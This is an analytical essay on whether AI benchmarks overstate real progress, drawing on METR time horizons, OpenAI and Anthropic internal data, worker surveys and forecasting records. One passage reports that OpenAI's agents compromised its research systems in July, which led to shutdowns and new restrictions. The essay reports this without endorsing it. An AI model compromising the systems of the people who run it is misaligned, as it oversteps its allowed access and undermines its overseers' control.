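METR's chart of 80% horizons, as Naam reproduces it, ends at four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate horizons for newer models. Among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points on the index went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. This rule gives about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its in-house figure, and about 6.2 hours for Google, 41 times its in-house figure. Nobody has measured an 80% horizon that long, so extrapolation error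 could explain part of the gap.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay formula turns these gaps into 18 months for OpenAI and 19 months for Google.

The comparison does not require the extrapolation. OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours at the 50% level, as worked out below. Press reports put the benchmark horizon in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at a working week, which makes the gap 18-fold, or a delay of 15 months. The gap in level therefore does not depend on Naam's choice of 80% or on the index.

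Part of the gap may exist because METR and OpenAI base their times on different people. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, an outsider might need well over an hour for one of the 16-minute tasks. A tenfold correction would cut the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold and the delay to about six months. A threefold correction, which seems more plausible as an average, would leave an 11-fold gap and a delay of about a year. If the estimates already describe a newcomer, no correction is needed.

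### Is the gap widening?

The more important part of Naam's argument concerns growth, which a constant difference between experts and outsiders would not affect. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of this claim when put into METR's time-horizon curve, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

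| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.9-fold over those seven months. The gap would have widened about threefold at an 80% success rate but only 1.5-fold at 50%. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap grew, but how much it grew depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

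Between March and October, the odds of success rose faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and made the two horizons grow at different speeds. The 80% horizon depends on how often AI fails at short tasks, and a better model may do little to prevent some of those failures, such as those caused by a nonsensical request or a broken tool.

Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. The 80% horizon at OpenAI would reach 8.8 hours in about two years if it doubled every five months, but in almost eight years if it doubled every 19 months.

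The 19-month figure is fragile, though, because the 80% horizon is always sensitive to small errors when success falls slowly with task length. If October's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 31% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would double to 32 minutes, even though the AI had done worse. OpenAI's charts cover more task lengths than the two groups here, so Naam's estimate should be steadier than this one.

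Naam raises OpenAI's figures to allow for failures that are not the AI's fault, namely those caused by ambiguous or unsolvable tasks or by errors in the agents' tools. He says the size of this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions, which seems right for the level gap. If one request in ten were impossible for anybody, success on the others in October would have been 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon calculated above would rise from 16 minutes to 26. That is a big change, but much smaller than the 33-fold gap.

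Unsolvable requests should be excluded from the comparison, because a human colleague would fail at them too. But ambiguous requests are a normal part of research, and their absence from benchmarks is one of the faults at issue, so correcting for them removes some of what Naam is trying to measure. The ideal correction would be to give people a sample of the same requests, much as METR used human patches for its baseline in the study with maintainers.

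Naam's period is also short and unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. From 7 August it confined Astra to higher-security environments. Teams had to rebuild their workflows, and some agents may have failed because of the new rules. A series that runs from June to October can't separate the effects of that disruption from slow improvement in the models.

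### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. The best outside evidence on Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

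METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

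That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

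METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks may matter more as AI does more of the research. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments overnight is most useful when a program can score each one, so AI-assisted research may improve models fastest on the abilities that benchmarks measure.

Passages quoted in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, show that besides the index, METR saw internal data on training efficiency, attributions of progress to particular staff, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. This is consistent with OpenAI's low success rates, because researchers who can spot a failed attempt quickly and run several agents at once may work much faster even with an agent that often fails.

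METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the overall speed-up is 1.9 times, AI would account for a rise to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be true, since spending also covers staff, data and experiments. But Anthropic had no comparable team working without AI, so either split between AI and other causes relies on judgement.

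Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

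Readers therefore have to take the conclusion largely on METR's word, though METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey on model use provided little evidence, partly because of its size and how it framed its questions.

### Why more code need not mean more product

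A company can count what its staff produce without judging whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Studies outside the AI companies find smaller increases. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that merged work about doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their work.

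One explanation is that writing code is only part of making a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, releases will rise by 30% when coding takes up about 36% of the total time:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.30.

The other 64% might be deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. If coding became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%. OpenAI similarly says that in its own research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort and become the bottleneck.

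Bottlenecks of this kind limit uplift even if AI is good at the work. The 30% figure might be the result of excellent coding and slow meetings. Still, coding benchmarks can mislead anyone who uses them to predict a software company's output, since even a perfect score would leave most of the schedule unchanged.

Other explanations are less favourable to AI. Programmers may be splitting the same work into more pieces, or building things that were not worth building before. The downloads suggest that some of this is happening, although a new release can also improve a program for its existing users.

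OpenAI's records are ambiguous in the same way. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. Fewer researchers were asking for help in a main internal support channel, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This is modest evidence that agents were solving real problems, because staff had nothing to gain by not asking for help. But comparing months can't isolate the effect of AI when staff, computing power and projects are also changing.

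### What technical workers report

Researchers can use surveys to ask people how their work would have gone without AI, a comparison that company records lack. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked survey respondents separately about gains in speed and value. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand gains a lot of speed, but little value if the dashboard doesn't matter much to their project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while three differently worded questions about value gave median gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these questions asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

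METR expected the speed-up to be higher because people take on more of the tasks that AI makes quick. Those tasks then make up a larger share of their work, so the average speed-up overstates what AI adds to their work as a whole. This is the same selection effect as in benchmarks, except that individual workers choose the tasks.

METR also doubts the size of the value figures, partly because developers in its first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for a common error, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

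METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In the two cases where it could see public output, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the change. A third respondent seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity.

Looking back, the median respondent said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. Developers in that trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up by a similar factor, 1.25. The survey's estimate may still be right, because its respondents were doing different work and value is not the same as speed.

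If people still overestimated by a factor of about 1.5 in 2026, a reported doubling of value would be a true gain of about a third. But there is no particular reason to think the error stayed constant, and it could have shrunk as people gained experience with agents.

The sample is another source of bias. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People who use AI heavily, and who reported larger gains, may have been more likely to respond. The results can show what this group believes, and its answers were broadly consistent with one another, with METR removing only 3% of responses for anomalies.

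Questions about what people would give up for AI have the same problem. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. At OpenAI, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, separately, 30% of its computing power. Infobae reported another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

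These answers suggest that people who use AI every day find it very valuable, but nobody had to pay the price they named. METR considers its own figures on this to be weak evidence and suggests actually removing some respondents' access for a month, which would amount to a small trial.

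## How forecasts of benchmark scores and of real-world outcomes fared

Forecasts are easier to check than survey answers about how much AI helps, since they come with a date and a number.

If people have a fair sense of how fast AI is improving in general, but benchmarks cover only the tasks where it improves fastest, then their forecasts of scores should be too low and their forecasts of real-world effects should be about right. If AI is improving faster than they expect at everything, both kinds of forecast should be too low.

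The comparison works best when the same people made both kinds of forecast at the same time, which is rare. Accurate forecasts of scores also prove little, because someone can extrapolate from a benchmark's past scores without any view of general ability.

### Experts who set scores too low

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the questions from November and December 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

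The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a test with only 15 problems. A reader commented on the article that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. A score of five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The experts were too cautious, but this result alone can't show by how much.

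An earlier study by the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The panel's forecasts about the world cannot be checked yet, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of its benchmark forecasts. Its median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, and the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

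### The same forecasters on both kinds of question

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, comes closer to a proper test. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table below shows the actual rise as a share of the forecast rise.

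| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise / forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
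| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so they did not systematically underestimate scores. The SWE-bench Verified error may be weak evidence about AI, because OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty tasks put a score of 88% out of reach. They badly underestimated revenue, which is the opposite of what the claim that benchmarks overstate general progress predicts.

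Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which included an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew 4.8-fold. One participant, writing in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, had also forecast revenue much too low, despite forecasting benchmark scores somewhat too high.

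Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a test score, since customers have to pay for the product. But revenue can rise without any improvement in AI as more people hear about a product, and some of the growth came from programming, the most heavily benchmarked kind of work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Claude Code reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

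The public-concern question seems to fit the claim better, but it measures Americans' worries, which may have little to do with what AI can do. Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, and it did. That change is hard to treat as a real-world outcome, though, because the rating depends on OpenAI's own evaluations. The laboratory trial with novices, which ran during the same year, found no clear benefit from AI.

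Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI suggests they were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Their forecasts of scores were far better than those of the Institute's experts. How much a benchmark score surprises someone therefore depends a good deal on whether they had been following its trend. Epoch AI thinks the forecasts of real-world effects were worse than the forecasts of scores partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from.

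### Grading a scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario included forecasts of both benchmark scores and real-world outcomes. The nonprofit's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

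Benchmark progress did not run ahead of the scenario's forecasts. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the speed predicted by a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

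OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, while the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach that valuation by June. AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario's schedule.

Only this last miss fits the claim, but it mostly reflects too high a starting estimate. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had discussed the grading, that the low mark came mainly from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The group had not found that the help was growing especially slowly.

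In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. But it had also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including one where progress had lagged badly. The higher estimate therefore does not necessarily mean that AI progress sped up.

Optimistic forecasts were least accurate on productivity. Experts had predicted a large speed-up in METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported that, while the trial was running, o4-mini beat the median human expert across five RE-Bench tasks when given 32 hours in total. RE-Bench is a useful guide to one part of AI research, but Epoch AI describes its tasks as "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel.

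Bold forecasts about AI as a whole also failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of such claims, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, which it marks mostly false. It also includes another that an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, which it marks false. People tend to remember such predictions because they were extreme, which makes the predictions poor evidence about forecasters in general.

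The record gives the claim mixed support. Benchmark scores surprised experts but not forecasters who followed the trends. Nearly all revenue forecasts were too low, and nearly all productivity forecasts were too high.

### Putting a number on the gap

Forecasters who rely on benchmarks know that scoring well is not the same as doing the job, and some try to estimate the difference. The most explicit attempt is the "benchmarks and gaps" method, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) developed for *AI 2027* in *Timelines Forecast*.

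One forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The definition excludes choosing which experiments to run. The first step was to predict when AI would saturate RE-Bench, defined as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. Extending the curve of scores gave a date in 2026.

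They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. They also asked forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. The figures are medians.

| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
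| Work from a vague goal, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work on the companies' own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Reach the required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The row about vague goals is the most relevant to selection for tractability. RE-Bench lets agents check their scores at any time. In the original runs, agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts about three times, so removing score checks should hurt agents' performance more than people's.

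Jurkovic based his estimate partly on METR's messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, AI's best success rate in early 2025 was about 60% for messy ones, a level it had passed on tidier ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the gap was seven months. He assumed that an AI able to handle month-long projects would already have learned about half of what it needed, and that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others. FutureSearch was more pessimistic because real projects involve many people whose wishes are unclear and keep changing.

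Lifland's own range for this row is 0.8 to 45 months. He expects rapid progress, but wrote that while progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, its real-world effects had been smaller than he expected. This pattern would follow if benchmarks were selected for tractability and so overstated general progress.

### How the method turns months into a date

The forecast wait is shorter than the total, because the method assumes that AI speeds up its own development as the gaps close. It assumes algorithms improve 5% to 60% faster at RE-Bench saturation than in 2024. By the time of the superhuman coder, they improve 8.5 times faster in Lifland's median estimate. He attributes half of all progress to algorithms and half to computing power.

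By a rough calculation with his medians, 42.5 months of progress would take about 20 calendar months. Replacing his six months in the row about vague goals with FutureSearch's 18.3 would add about six months, and replacing it with 45, the top of his own range, would add about 19. If AI gave no extra help, the progress would take the full 42.5 months.

The assumed speed-up roughly halves the time needed to close each gap, but it is open to the same doubt as the benchmarks. An AI that needs to be given a test for every task may help researchers much less than its scores suggest.

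Lifland's median from this method was December 2028, compared with 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In May 2025 his median moved to March 2030 after he allowed for research getting harder as it advances, among other changes. The AI Futures Project's replacement model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the same milestone about five years later than one of the original calculations. It attributed about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI that cannot yet do all the coding. Changes to the modelling had moved the group's views more than new evidence about AI had.

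### How long a task is long enough

The group's other approach extrapolates METR's time horizon until it is long enough for an automated coder, and allows for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work by requiring a longer horizon. In April 2025 Lifland thought that an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured against the best people, but ten years on METR's tasks. That 20-fold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his doubling time of 4.5 months.

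Part of that factor adjusts for the tidiness of the tasks, and part for the skill of the people METR timed. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch points out that METR compares AI with competent professionals, whereas a superhuman coder must beat the best engineer at a leading company.

Nobody knows the right threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked in December 2025 whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, or roughly three and a half years at four months each. In early 2026 he cut his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is worth about six months, and it helped to move his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off its human programmers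 than stop using AI to write code.)

The shape of the curve matters as much. Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of the horizon gets easier, because an AI that can manage a year-long project should not find a two-year one much harder. With a constant doubling time instead, his December date moved back five years, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of four months, it was 2030.

### Extending uplift instead

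The group now gives most weight to a method that skips benchmarks and extends uplift. If *U* is how many times faster programmers work with AI, then *U* − 1 is the gain, and the method assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The wait is

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months.

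This handles the level gap and the growth gap separately, which makes it easy to see what each would do to the date.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.3 | 5 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 1.3 | 10 months | 60 months | August 2031 |

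Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift is 1.04, from METR's second trial. Overestimating today's uplift makes a forecast too early by a fixed amount, while overestimating how fast uplift grows causes an error that increases with the length of the wait.

The evidence for the growth rate is weak. In staff surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The earlier figure is a median from 30 heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months.

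The group argues that employees probably exaggerate, but that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. That does not hold when uplift is close to 1. If staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5 both times, as programmers did in METR's first trial, true uplift would be 0.83 and then 2.7. AI would have gone from slowing people down to speeding them up, so the gain would have no doubling time.

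### Should past errors shorten the forecast?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for the arrival of general AI, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. Similar experts have underestimated benchmark scores for years, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to expect general AI sooner.

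One side says the forecasting errors were about tests. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects general AI to take decades. Someone with that view can still expect scores to rise quickly if they think scores are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that better methods can raise scores quickly while useful products and widespread adoption take much longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, forecast that by the end of 2025 no system would solve more than four of the tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. That forecast is compatible with rapidly rising benchmark scores.

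Revenue is the strongest evidence against the view that AI has surprised forecasters only on tests. A group of forecasters who predicted benchmark scores about right underestimated AI revenue by nearly half. Erdil's side can answer that sales depend on how many people try a product, and that an AI can be worth paying for long before it can replace anyone. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the argument that slow adoption keeps AI's effects behind its scores, because paid adoption was faster than the optimists expected.

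On the other side, Kokotajlo says that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another in the past ten years. He thinks two remaining limitations are serious, in learning continually on the job and in learning from few examples, but he is not sure that AI needs to overcome either to speed up AI research dramatically. Lifland's instinct is that an AI that can do long, difficult projects with good feedback will not find vague ones much harder, since long projects contain many vague steps. Jurkovic's delays of seven and 15 months support Kokotajlo and Lifland, as does the improvement in METR's ratings of evaluations designed by AI.

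A weakness in Kokotajlo's argument is that the limitations AI has overcome may have been the tractable ones, since a limitation becomes famous when someone states it clearly enough to test, and a clear test gives developers something to train on. *Comments on AI 2027* makes a related objection to the benchmarks-and-gaps method, arguing that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but concedes that people once thought an AI would need general intelligence to play chess well.

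Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for gaps they might have overlooked. Lifland allowed 5.5 of his 42.5 months, or 13%, and FutureSearch allowed 20%. If the overlooked gaps were as large as all the listed ones combined, Lifland's total would rise to 74 months, almost exactly what FutureSearch estimated.
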